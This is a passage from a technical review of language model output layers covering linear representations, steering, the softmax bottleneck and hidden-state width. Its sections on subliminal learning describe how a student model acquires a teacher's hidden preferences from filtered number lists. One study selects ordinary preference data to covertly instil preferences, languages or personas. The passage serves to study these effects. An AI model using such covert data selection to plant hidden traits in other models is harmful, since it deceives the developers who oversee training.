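The log-odds formula holds only for the last hidden state, so the theorems of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues do not cover linear directions in the middle of a network. By December 2025, Lee and colleagues had counted 612 papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", many of which simply assume it holds.

Experiments have found linear directions in earlier layers for some concepts, but not for all. In a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black from white stones with 62% to 75% accuracy. They distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy, so the result depended on which distinction the probes were trained to make. Probes for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B,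 days of the week and months of the year lie on circles, which no single direction can describe. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations of relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not of relations whose words occur together less often, such as company and chief executive.

### Mixtures of softmaxes

Changing the output layer can remove the linearity even at the last step. In a mixture of softmaxes, let P_k be the distribution from the k-th hidden state, h_k, and π_k its weight. The odds of a over b are then

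P(a)/P(b) = Σ_k r_k exp(h_k·(w_a − w_b)), where r_k = π_k P_k(b) / Σ_j π_j P_j(b)

Within each softmax, the log-odds are still linear in that softmax's hidden state. The mixture's odds are a weighted average of the odds in each softmax. The weights r_k depend on the probability of b in each softmax, which depends on the vectors of all the other tokens through Z(h_k). The mixture's log-odds are therefore not linear in any one hidden state, and no fixed direction gives them.

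In a mixture of softmaxes, parallel difference vectors no longer give a concept one direction, and log-odds no longer divide exactly among components. For example, the mixture of two softmaxes that gave 0.4 each to king and woman and 0.1 each to queen and man has log-odds of 1.39 for king over queen and −1.39 for man over woman. It favours the male word in one pair and the female word in the other, even though the two pairs have identical difference vectors and the same log-odds within each softmax, 2.06 in the first and −2.06 in the second.

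### Adding a direction to the hidden state

Steering is a technique that changes the hidden state h. By the same formula, adding a vector s to h changes the log-odds of every token pair by s·(w_a − w_b). Pairs for which w_a − w_b is perpendicular to s keep their log-odds, and all others shift, even if they are unrelated to the concept.

Park and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper on 15 prompts whose next word should be "king". They added a gender vector, the male-to-female direction multiplied by Cov(w)⁻¹. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose steadily, while the log-odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest intervention made "woman" the most likely word and "queen" the second most likely.

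Probabilities can change even where log-odds do not. For example, we can add a fifth token, person, at (0.5, 0) to the four-token model. Moving the hidden state from (1, 2) to (1, −2) then turns a strong preference for male words into an equally strong one for female words. The logit of person stays at 0.5 and the log-odds of king over man stay at 1. But the probability of person rises from 0.06 to 0.18 at the halfway point, (1, 0), and falls back to 0.06 by the end, because the male words' logits drop before the female words' logits have risen enough to make up for it.

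In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues found the same effect in Google's Gemma-3-4B. They steered the model from base verbs towards third-person forms after a text ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". As adding the direction to h shifted the prediction from "maintain" to "maintains", much of the probability went to unrelated tokens such as "to".

Their remedy, dual steering, moves the average unembedding vector, Σ_y P(y) w_y, along the concept direction instead of moving h. They proved that this reaches a chosen value of h·u with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original distribution. In their tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image–text model, it kept the probabilities of unrelated outputs closer to their original values than ordinary steering did. The proof that it best preserves unrelated concepts assumes the direction captures the concept perfectly,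 but directions found by real probes do not.

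## 2025 to 2026: How raising one token's probability raises others

Steering shifts the log-odds of many token pairs that have nothing to do with the intended concept. Training can have the same side effect, even when it aims at a single token. If the hidden state moves from h to h + t w_a, for some positive number t, the logit of each token y changes by

(h + t w_a)·w_y − h·w_y = t (w_a·w_y)

The logit of y rises if the two unembedding vectors have a positive inner product and falls if it is negative.

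A token's probability can fall even while its logit rises, because other logits may rise more. To increase log P(a) as fast as possible, training moves h along w_a − w̄, where w̄ = Σ_v P(v) w_v is the average unembedding vector under the current probabilities. A small step of size η in that direction changes log P(y) by

η (w_a − w̄)·(w_y − w̄)

This expression is symmetric in a and y, so in any one context, a small push towards a raises log P(y) by as much as an equal push towards y raises log P(a).

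In the four-token model at h = (0, 0), where every token has probability 0.25, a small step towards king raises log P(man) by 0.75η and lowers log P(queen) by the same amount. At h = (1, 1), king has probability 0.64, and a further step towards king lowers the probability of every other token, including man. The probability of man still rises relative to that of woman, because the log-odds between them are 2h₂ and the step increases h₂.

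### A floor on the overlaps

A push along one unembedding vector would leave all other logits alone only if the vectors were all perpendicular, and d dimensions have room for only d perpendicular vectors. The Welch bound, from 1974, gives the least overlap that V vectors must have. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) contains a short derivation. Scale every vector to length one, so that the inner products are cosines, and let G be the V × V table of all of them. The diagonal entries of G are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to V. Its rank is at most d, so at most d eigenvalues are nonzero, and the squares of at most d numbers that add up to V must sum to at least V²/d. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries of G. Removing the V diagonal ones and averaging over the other V(V − 1) entries gives

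average squared cosine ≥ (V − d) / (d (V − 1))

For V = 128,000 and d = 4,096, the average squared cosine is at least 0.000236. The largest squared cosine is at least the average, so at least one pair of vectors has a cosine of magnitude 0.015 or more.

This is a lower bound, and real overlaps can be much larger. The typical cosine between random directions is barely above the bound, but among the eight billion pairs that 128,000 of them form, the largest is about 0.1. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) also gives versions of the bound for higher powers of the cosine, but these are uninformative here unless V exceeds about 8.4 million, and no version identifies which tokens overlap.

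Even small overlaps can matter. Suppose that all the vectors are equally long and a push raises token a's logit by 10. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.015 with w_a gains 0.15, which raises its odds relative to an unaffected token by 16%. With a cosine of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured how much the token vectors overlap in the output layers of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia). The average squared cosine between vectors was roughly 1/d, where d is their dimension, with a lot of scatter. This is about the same average overlap as between random vectors.

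Some tied models have much larger cosines. *Representational Capacity* reports the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines between token vectors, which is 0.40 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.09 for Gemma 2 27B. Random vectors would give about 0.03 for either model. Models with high values usually have an average cosine well above zero, so their vectors share a common component. This component doesn't affect the probabilities, so raw cosines can exaggerate the coupling. Subtracting w̄, as in the formula above, removes the common component.

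### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that never mentions them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They gave one copy of the model, the teacher, a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) saying that it loves wolves. The teacher then continued lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discarded any answer that contained anything else. A second copy, the student, trained on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the teacher's prompt.

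Nief and colleagues asked the student 50 different questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in this model only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues also found it for eagles, owls and wolves, but not for dolphins.

### Entangled tokens

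In the blog post *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that the coupling of logits explains the transfer. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, some unrelated tokens must share directions in the output layer, and they call such tokens entangled. On their account, the prompt about owls raises the probability of "owl" even while the teacher writes numbers. This also raises the probability of an entangled number such as "087", which then appears more often in the lists. Learning to write "087" more often raises the student's probability of "owl".

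The researchers looked for entangled numbers by telling Qwen2.5-7B to love an animal, asking for its favourite animal, and noting which number had the highest probability as the answer. When they reversed the prompt and told the model that it loved the number 23, the probability of "cat" as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7.

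For most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's original number lists than in other animals' lists. In GPT-4.1 nano, preventing the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5% cut the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%. Low-probability tokens therefore carry some but not all of the signal in that model.

Zur and colleagues connect entanglement to the softmax bottleneck, but part of their reasoning is wrong. They say a model gives unrelated tokens some probability, even when the answer is obvious, because its hidden state is narrow, but a softmax does this at any width. Their tests also measure the whole network's behavior. A prompt about the number 23 passes through every layer, so the link between 23 and cats need not come from the unembedding vectors.

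### Testing the link in the output layer

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, compared the vectors directly, using 18 animals and the 1,110 number tokens of Llama 3.1. For each animal, Velmurugan correlated the cosine between the animal's and each number's unembedding vectors with the log-probability of the animal after a prompt praising that number. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion one, which accounts for only a few per cent of the variation.

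Velmurugan also ran each model on one number prompt, took the hidden state at the last position halfway through the network, and inserted it into a run on another number prompt. The coefficient was 0.77 in the larger model and 0.04 in the smaller one, where 1 would mean that the final animal score follows the inserted state completely. So in the larger model, most of the number's influence on the answer was already in place halfway through the network.

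Qwen models split numbers into several tokens, so "087" has no unembedding vector of its own. Velmurugan scored whole three-digit numbers in two small Qwen3 models and found that a number's probability after an animal prompt was not positively associated with the animal's probability after the number prompt (both correlations were about −0.05). Averaging the score per token across numbers of different lengths gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.23, but these disappeared after controlling for length.

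Instruction tuning can also create the links. In Llama-3.2-1B, *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) found entangled numbers for owls, eagles, wolves and bears only after instruction tuning, and none for cats, dogs, elephants and dolphins in either version. V and d are the same in both versions, so a narrow output layer cannot by itself determine which tokens become entangled. It can still contribute. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) stopped a preference for a single token from spreading by removing the overlap between that token's vector and its neighbours, but did not find that this overlap was the main route in number sequences.

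The number of number tokens also limits what the output layer can pass on by itself. Suppose that the teacher's preference shifts h by the same vector s in every context, and that the student learns the shortest shift that reproduces the teacher's log-odds among numbers. Those log-odds depend on s only through the products s·(w_m − w_n) for pairs of number tokens m and n, so the student recovers only the part of s that lies in the space spanned by the differences w_m − w_n. That space has at most 1,109 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, and about a dozen of 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has ten digits and a few separators. The effect still occurs in Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the layers below the output layer account for most of it.

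### Divergence tokens and the form of training

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues traced subliminal learning to a small number of "divergence tokens", where teacher and student would predict different tokens. When they left these tokens out of the student's training, the effect disappeared. They argued that the effect needs neither entangled tokens nor the leakage of low probabilities through sampling.

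Nief and colleagues found further evidence that the signal does not depend on rare tokens. For cats, the transfer was strongest when the teacher always wrote its most likely digit, though for eagles more random sampling worked better. A coupling between logits could still produce some divergence tokens. If a preference for owls adds 0.15 to the logit of one digit relative to another, it changes the teacher's first choice only where the two logits were within 0.15 of each other.

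The usual experiments leave the unembedding matrix fixed and train the student with LoRA, which adds a learned low-rank matrix to each of the other weight matrices. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and the system prompts, which identified the model as either Qwen or ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
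|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The effect is strong only when the two prompts match, so training does not shift h by the same vector in every context. In students trained with the Qwen prompt, switching on the learned weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while switching them on everywhere else restored very little. The relevant weight changes were mainly in the feedforward layers of the first half of the network.

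The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights freely, and they concluded that it is an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirmed that it is usually absent under full fine-tuning, but found that explicit penalties can bring it back. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes transfer without LoRA from a teacher that was steered instead of prompted. Low rank is therefore one constraint that favours the effect, but the effect can occur without it.

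### Log-linearity in the prompt

A broader explanation starts from a different kind of linearity. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, assume that for a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a complete response r,

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s)·ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a vector that depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is a vector that depends only on the user's prompt and the response. The output layer, by contrast, gives

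log P(r | s, p) = Σ_i [h_i·w_{r_i} − log Z(h_i)]

where r_i is the i-th token of the response and h_i is the hidden state before it. This equation is exact, but each h_i can depend on s in any way the network can compute. Knowing how a system prompt changes the answers to 10,000 questions would then say nothing certain about the next question. If the first formula held exactly with vectors of 10,000 numbers, enough independent measurements would fix φ(s), and with it the effect of the system prompt on every other answer.

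The assumption has a simple consequence for subliminal learning. Write ∅ for an empty system prompt and v = φ(s) − φ(∅). Then

log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | ∅, p) ≈ v·ψ(p, r)

The left-hand side, averaged over responses from a teacher with system prompt s, is a KL divergence, which is never negative. So the teacher's number lists point in the direction v on average, even if each list does so only slightly. Lecture notes of the same title by Syla and Li (2026), from a talk by one of the paper's co-authors, add the working assumption that fine-tuning mostly moves φ(∅) and leaves ψ alone. Under that assumption, training on many such lists moves φ(∅) towards φ(s), as if the student had received the teacher's prompt.

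Evidence for the approximation comes from the tables of histories and futures that Golowich and colleagues measured in 2025. The lecture notes put the required rank at about 10,000, but the tables' singular values fall so slowly that an approximation of that rank is rough.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the theory on ordinary preference data, a record of which of two answers people preferred. They used the theory to select examples that should favour a chosen behaviour, leaving out any openly related to that behaviour. Models trained on these examples acquired particular preferences, replied in a language that did not appear in the data, or took on a different persona. According to the abstract of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same examples worked on models with different architectures, which fits the idea that ψ is roughly the same in all of them.

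Transfer through number lists is different because the teacher and student must start from the same weights. If a shared ψ were enough, the lists would also work on unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher acts almost like a random network when writing numbers, so the link between a preference and particular digits is arbitrary, and only a model with nearly the same weights shares it. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers in the answers destroys the signal. The two kinds of transfer may therefore have different causes.

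## 2024 to 2026: How wide the hidden state needs to be

A model needs a hidden state with V − 1 dimensions to reproduce every possible distribution over V tokens exactly, because it must be able to set every log-odds separately. It needs far fewer if it only has to give the right probabilities to the likely tokens. Real text may need fewer still, because it contains only a small part of the possible distributions. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups calculated or measured how many dimensions each of these goals requires.

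### One token in first place

If only the most likely token matters, two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary. Godey and Artzi proved this by placing the token vectors on a circle of radius one and pointing the hidden state h along the vector of the token that should be most likely.

The proof places no limit on the length of h. With 128,000 evenly spaced tokens, the top token's logit is higher than its neighbours' by only about 1.2 billionths of the length of h. Giving that token a probability of 0.9 requires a gap of 2.9, so h would have to be about 2.4 billion times as long as a token vector. At that size, consecutive numbers in the usual 32-bit format are 256 apart, too far apart to store the gap. The proof shows that the rank limit does not stop a model from ranking the right token first, but no one could build a working model this way.

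*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) uses a similar two-dimensional arrangement as a building block, and also multiplies W by a constant that can be as large as necessary. Its proof guarantees that the valid next tokens together get nearly all the probability, but does not determine how that probability is split among them.

### The top m tokens

Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, asked for how many of the most likely tokens, m, an output layer can produce accurate probabilities at once. They proved that even a random unembedding matrix can do this for "rather large values of m", and experiments on random and trained matrices supported this. They also derived upper limits on the number of probabilities that any trained matrix can set.

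*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outlines the proof. Write W_m for the m rows of W that belong to the chosen tokens and 1 for a vector of m ones. The shortest hidden state that gives each chosen token a logit of exactly 1 is

h = W_mᵀ (W_m W_mᵀ)⁻¹ 1

If the entries of W are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the squared length of this h is about m/(d − m). The other tokens' vectors are independent of h, so their logits are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation about √(m/(d − m)). With d = 4,096 and m = 10, the standard deviation is about 0.05, and the highest logit among 128,000 other tokens is about 0.22, well below 1.

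Making h longer increases this lead, which gives the chosen tokens more of the probability. At 15 times the length, the ten chosen tokens have logits of 15, and all the others together get about 0.5% of the probability. If the token vectors had length one, h would have length 47, compared with 2.4 billion on the circle. For unequal probabilities, we can add a second vector to h that gives each chosen token y an extra logit of log P*(y). Finding this vector means solving m equations in d unknowns, so a solution exists.

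The same arithmetic gives a rough value of m for a model of this size. With 140 chosen tokens, there is about a 1% chance that any other token outranks them. With 250, about six other tokens typically do. These estimates assume randomly chosen sets of tokens and random vectors. In trained models, the vectors for words such as king, queen, man and woman form near-parallelograms, which make some small sets of related words harder to put on top than a random set.

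The formula for h requires inverting a different matrix for every set of tokens, and the post's author doubts that trained networks compute it. The post describes another solution, which a small network learned in training. The network received a weighted sum of the vectors of k random tokens and had to spread its probability evenly over those tokens. It learned to give each token a code, which is a random-looking subset of the hidden units. The hidden layer switches on every unit in the code of at least one of the k tokens. The output layer then scores each token by how many of its own units are on, so the k tokens tie for first place because all their units are on.

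Occasionally, the codes of the k tokens together cover every unit of another token, which then gets an equal share of the probability. Similarly, a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set in computer memory, never misses a member but occasionally accepts an outsider. By the standard Bloom filter formula, ten tokens out of 128,000 need about 340 units to keep the chance of accepting any other token at 1%. The author points out that there is no evidence that real language models work like this.

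### Every set of k tokens

Making a random set of tokens tie for first place is easier than making every set do so. On the circle, two tokens can tie only if they are neighbours, so with 128,000 tokens, only 128,000 of the 8.2 billion pairs can tie. In three dimensions, the vectors are at best the corners of a solid, and two tokens can tie only if an edge joins their corners. A tetrahedron has an edge between every two of its four corners, but any solid with more corners has some pairs that no edge joins, such as the opposite corners of a cube.

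In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) considered true distributions that give each of k tokens a probability of 1/k and all others zero. They proved that, when V is at least 2k + 2, a single unembedding matrix can represent all such distributions if and only if d is at least 2k. A softmax never outputs zero, so "represent" means that the probabilities get as close as desired to the true ones as h grows longer in a fixed direction.

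As h grows, the softmax approaches an even split among the tokens with the highest logit. It can therefore approach an even split over a set of k tokens when some h gives all k the same logit and every other token a lower one. Geometrically, the token vectors are the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional solid, and the k tokens must be exactly the corners of one of its faces. A polytope is k-neighbourly if every set of up to k corners forms a face. The theorem thus becomes a question about which dimensions allow a k-neighbourly polytope with V corners, which geometers had settled by the 1960s.

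To see that 2k dimensions are enough, give each token y its own number t_y and put its vector at (t_y, t_y², …, t_y^d). The logit h·w_y is then a polynomial in t_y of degree d, and its coefficients are the entries of h. For a set S of k tokens, choose h so that

h·w_y = C − r(t_y), where r(t) = Π_{s in S} (t − t_s)²

and C is a constant that cancels in the softmax. The polynomial r has degree 2k, which is at most d. It is zero at the k chosen tokens and positive everywhere else, so the k tokens tie for the highest logit.

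Suppose that d = 4, that king, queen, man, woman and person have t = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that king and woman should tie as the most probable tokens. Then r(t) = (t − 1)²(t − 4)², and expanding it gives h = (40, −33, 10, −1). The logits are 16 for king and woman, 12 for queen and man, and 0 for person. King and woman each have a probability of 0.49, and scaling h up moves this towards 0.5. Further tokens at t = 6, 7 and so on would have even lower logits. Four dimensions are also enough to make any other pair of tokens tie for first place.

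To see why fewer dimensions are not enough, suppose that d is at most 2k − 1. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 token vectors split into two groups, neither of which can rank entirely above the other. The smaller group has at most k tokens. If it has exactly k, the model cannot represent it. If it has fewer, take two sets of k tokens that share only this group. If the model could represent both sets, adding their hidden states would put exactly the shared tokens on top, which is impossible.

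The theorem covers only even splits, but this construction also works for uneven ones. Any d + 1 vectors on the curve are affinely independent, so a fixed part of h can set any log-odds among the k tokens while the growing part suppresses all other tokens.

For d = 4,096, the limit is k = 2,048. The table compares the limits for four current models with the estimate for random vectors and a randomly chosen set, again using a 1% chance of an outsider.

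| Model | d | Largest k for every set, ideal vectors | Tokens in a random set, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,560 | 1,280 | about 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 1,440 | about 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 2,048 | about 140 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5,120 | 2,560 | about 170 |

The limit applies to the worst case. A model with d below 2k fails on at least one set of k tokens, but that set may never come up in text, and the model may still approximate it.

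### The price of small errors

The vectors on the curve work only if the network computes h almost exactly. In the example with five tokens, an error in h of 0.05% of its length is enough to give "man" the same score as "woman". As k grows, the gap between the scores of the chosen tokens and the others shrinks very quickly. Lengthening h widens the gap but magnifies the error by the same factor.

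Zucchet and colleagues made this trade-off precise. Let the token vectors have length at most one and let h have length β. For a hidden state of length one in the same direction, let μ be the gap between the lowest chosen logit and the highest other logit, and let ν be the largest difference between two chosen logits. As long as βν is at most 1, the KL divergence from the even split is at most

2.72 (βν)² + ((V − k)/k) exp(−βμ)

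Without errors, ν is zero and β can grow until the second term vanishes. Errors make ν positive, so a large β increases the first term, and the output layer needs a large gap μ at a moderate β.

Zucchet and colleagues used results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to prove that random token vectors give a gap of about 1/√k for every set of k tokens at once. This requires d to be at least a constant times k log(V/k). With V = 128,000, the logarithm is 9.5 for k = 10 and 4.1 for k = 2,048. The proof doesn't give the constant, so it can't be used to calculate a specific k for d = 4,096. The required width still grows almost in proportion to k, but a real model can handle considerably fewer than d/2 tokens.

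They also studied how many contexts one output layer can learn when only W is trained. They gave each context a random hidden state and a random set of k tokens. The number of contexts the layer could learn grew in proportion to its number of weights, V times d, and fell as k rose. With V = d = 128, the layer could learn about 1,030 contexts for k = 4 and 385 for k = 16.

### Ambiguous contexts in trained models

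Real next-token distributions are uneven, so Zucchet and colleagues measured the ambiguity of a context by its effective support size, the exponential of the entropy. An even split among k tokens has an effective support size of k. Godey and Artzi found that a non-negligible number of contexts in web text have an entropy above 5 in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with d = 4,096. If the unit is the nat, an entropy of 5 is an effective support of about 150 tokens, far below the theoretical limit of 2,048 but close to the estimate for random vectors.

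To compare a model with a known distribution, Zucchet and colleagues counted which word follows each pair of words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They generated new text from these counts and trained a four-layer, four-million-parameter transformer on 100 million tokens of it. Among word pairs that were equally common in the training data, the model's KL divergence from the true distribution was larger for the more ambiguous pairs. The model consistently gave too much probability to words that never follow the pair.

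They then changed one factor at a time. More parameters and longer training improved the predictions about equally for all contexts. A wider hidden state improved them for ambiguous contexts and barely changed them where the next word was nearly certain, as the theorem would suggest. But training on the full true distribution instead of single sampled next words had a similar effect. Part of the difficulty with ambiguous contexts therefore comes from noisy training examples and would remain in a model of any width. The experiment also doesn't establish that there was any distribution the output layer couldn't represent.

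The true distribution of natural text is unknown, so Zucchet and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 as a stand-in and measured how far the one-billion-parameter version was from it. They estimated how common each context was by counting how many other contexts had a similar hidden state in the larger model, using 100,000 passages of 512 tokens from an open training corpus. Among equally common contexts, the two models' predictions differed more on the ambiguous ones. Some rare contexts were exceptions, where both models could copy the answer from earlier in the passage.

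This is weaker evidence than the test on stories. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model is itself far from the true distribution, and that similarity of hidden states is a rough measure of frequency. The comparison also provides little evidence about width, since the two models differ in size as well as width.

### Small models that got worse during training

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, looked for signs of the bottleneck in the Pythia models, whose developers released many intermediate checkpoints. In the models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss on the training corpus fell and then rose late in training. The 160-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 24.6 at its best checkpoint and 32.9 at its last on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its accuracy on science questions fell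 from 79.6% to 73.4%. They also fitted a curve to the larger models' losses that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data. At the end of training, the small models were on average 8% worse than the curve predicted.

The decline coincided with a change in the last layer. In the models with 160 million parameters or fewer, whose hidden sizes are at most 768, the final hidden states for different contexts came to point in nearly the same direction. The singular values of W became more uniform during training, until one abruptly became much larger than the others. The hidden states of the 410-million-parameter model, with d = 1,024, did not collapse this way, though its loss also rose.

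These models also differ in depth and number of parameters, so the timing alone is not enough to establish that width was the cause. In a more direct test, Godey and colleagues froze the hidden states of larger pretrained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Performance began to fall noticeably when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size. This may overstate the necessary width, because the hidden states came from models trained with a full output layer, and a network trained with a narrow one from the start could adapt its hidden states to it.

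A rank of 1,000 is well below the hidden sizes of current large models, but Godey and colleagues also reported a much higher rank for the text itself. They built tables of observed next-token probabilities, with one row for each four-token context in a corpus, using vocabularies of 30,000 and 50,000 tokens. They computed how closely lower-rank tables could approximate them. A rank of 1,000 to 2,000 halved the error, but it became negligible only at a rank of 10,000 to 15,000. They concluded that the rank of real next-token distributions is high compared with usual hidden sizes.

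However, these are tables of probabilities, while the softmax bottleneck limits the rank of the logits, which can be very different. If only one token could follow each context, and every token followed at least one context, each row of the probability table would have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the table would have rank V. Yet by the circle argument, an output layer with d = 2 could match it as closely as desired. Many four-token contexts occur only a few times in a corpus, and their rows look much like this. The 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions therefore do not measure how wide a hidden state has to be.

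Their own results support this. They proved that the loss from a low-rank output layer shrinks as the layer gets closer to an ideal W, but noted that the relation is not particularly strong. In Pythia-1B, performance began to drop only when the error of the low-rank approximation reached about 60% of the size of W.

### A table of logits fitted to the training text

Izzo tested the logits themselves by comparing them with the empirical next-token distribution, which records how often each token followed a given context in the training data, as a share of that context's occurrences. An unrestricted model that minimised its training loss would reproduce these shares exactly. Izzo counted them in the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, for a sample of about 84,000 contexts. The sample included short and long contexts, both common and rare, so that contexts occurring only once would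 not dominate it.

Izzo then removed the network and kept only the output layer. Each context got its own hidden state of 2,560 trainable numbers, the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and each token got an unembedding vector of the same length. Training adjusted the hidden states and unembedding vectors to bring the softmax of their inner products close to the empirical distributions. Only the rank limit restricted the result.

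Izzo measured the fit by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It was far closer than the fit of any trained Pythia model, including the largest, with 12 billion parameters. This result counts against Yang and colleagues' hypothesis that language has too high a rank for an ordinary output layer, at least as an explanation of the errors of models this wide.

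Izzo's main caveat is that the sample is small. The 84,000 contexts are a tiny fraction of the roughly 300 billion predictions the Pythia models made during training. Izzo argues that the comparison is less unequal than it seems because the sampled contexts occur about 254 billion times in the corpus. But repeated occurrences make each row of the table more accurate without adding rows, and a table with more rows is harder to fit with the same unembedding vectors. The free fit had about 215 million adjustable numbers in its hidden states alone. Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank structure persists in a larger sample.

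The theorem of Zucchet and colleagues suggests which additional contexts would matter. With d = 2,560 and ideal vectors, any number of contexts can fit at once if each has at most 1,280 possible next tokens. Long contexts usually have far fewer, and one with only one possible continuation needs just two dimensions. The contexts that are hard to fit are short, common ones, such as a single frequent word, which thousands of different tokens can follow. Few such contexts exist, but this argument ignores the precision that ideal vectors require.

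The trained models did best on the contexts that should be easy according to the theory. For about 20% of the sample, the model's distribution matched the empirical one almost perfectly, with a total variation distance of at most 0.0056. Frequent contexts with high entropy were unexpectedly hard, as in the tests by Zucchet and colleagues. For the larger models, two runs with different random starting weights and data orders were closer to each other than to the empirical distribution, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the remaining errors. Izzo notes that the two largest Pythia models had incorrectly specified initial weights, which may have made them worse.

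Some of the distance is not an error, because a context that occurs twice in the corpus has an empirical distribution with at most two tokens, and a good model should give some probability to others. This explanation is weak for common contexts. For these, the fitted table shows that suitable hidden states of 2,560 numbers exist, at least for the contexts in the sample, and that the trained networks did not produce them. A network has to compute its hidden states from the text with weights that all contexts share. According to Godey and Artzi, the gradient that trains those weights loses most of its magnitude when it is backpropagated through W.

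## 2026: Training through a narrow output layer, and designs to replace it

Godey and Artzi argue that a narrow output layer does more harm by weakening the gradient during training than by limiting what the model can express.

### The logit gradient

The training loss in a context is −log P(y) for the token y that came next. Its derivative with respect to a token's logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the one that came next. Averaged over every occurrence of the context, this becomes

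g_y = P(y) − N(y)

where N(y) is the share of occurrences that token y followed. The list of all V values is the logit gradient, g. The layers below the output layer receive only its product with the unembedding matrix:

Wᵀg = Σ_y [P(y) − N(y)] w_y

This is the familiar slope of the loss with respect to h, the model's average unembedding vector minus the observed one.

Suppose the four-token model has h = (0, 0), so every token has probability 0.25, and the next word is king. The logit gradient g is −0.75 for king and 0.25 for each of the others. Multiplying g by Wᵀ gives (−0.5, −1), so training moves h along (0.5, 1). That raises the logit of king by 1.5 and the logit of man by 1, and lowers the other two. Changing the logits directly along −g would have lowered man, queen and woman equally.

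We can split g into a part that changing h can produce and a remainder perpendicular to anything that changing h can produce. The remainder is −0.25 for king, 0.25 for queen, 0.5 for man and 0 for woman, and Wᵀ maps it to zero. The two parts are equally long, so the part that Wᵀ does not remove has 71% of the length of g.

### The rank of one training step

Godey and Artzi compare the rank of the gradient with the rank of the change that training can make. A gradient step changes the stacked hidden states H by ΔH and W by ΔW, and the table of logits changes by

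(H + ΔH)(W + ΔW)ᵀ − HWᵀ = ΔH Wᵀ + H ΔWᵀ + ΔH ΔWᵀ

The last term is negligible for a small step, and the other two each have rank at most d, so to first order the change has rank at most 2d. This bound holds for steps of any size, because the logit tables before and after the step both have rank at most d. It therefore follows from the limit on what the model can express.

The table of logit gradients can have a far higher rank. Suppose each of n contexts had only one continuation in the training data, as "earth" might always follow "down to", and these n continuations are all different tokens. The rows for these contexts and the columns for these tokens form a square block. Each row of the block has one negative entry, P(y) − 1, for its own continuation y, and its other entries are positive probabilities. Because the probabilities of all V tokens add up to 1, the negative entry is larger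 in absolute value than the sum of the others in its row whenever n is smaller than V. A square matrix with this property is invertible, so the gradient table has rank at least n. If n = V, its rank is at least V − 1.

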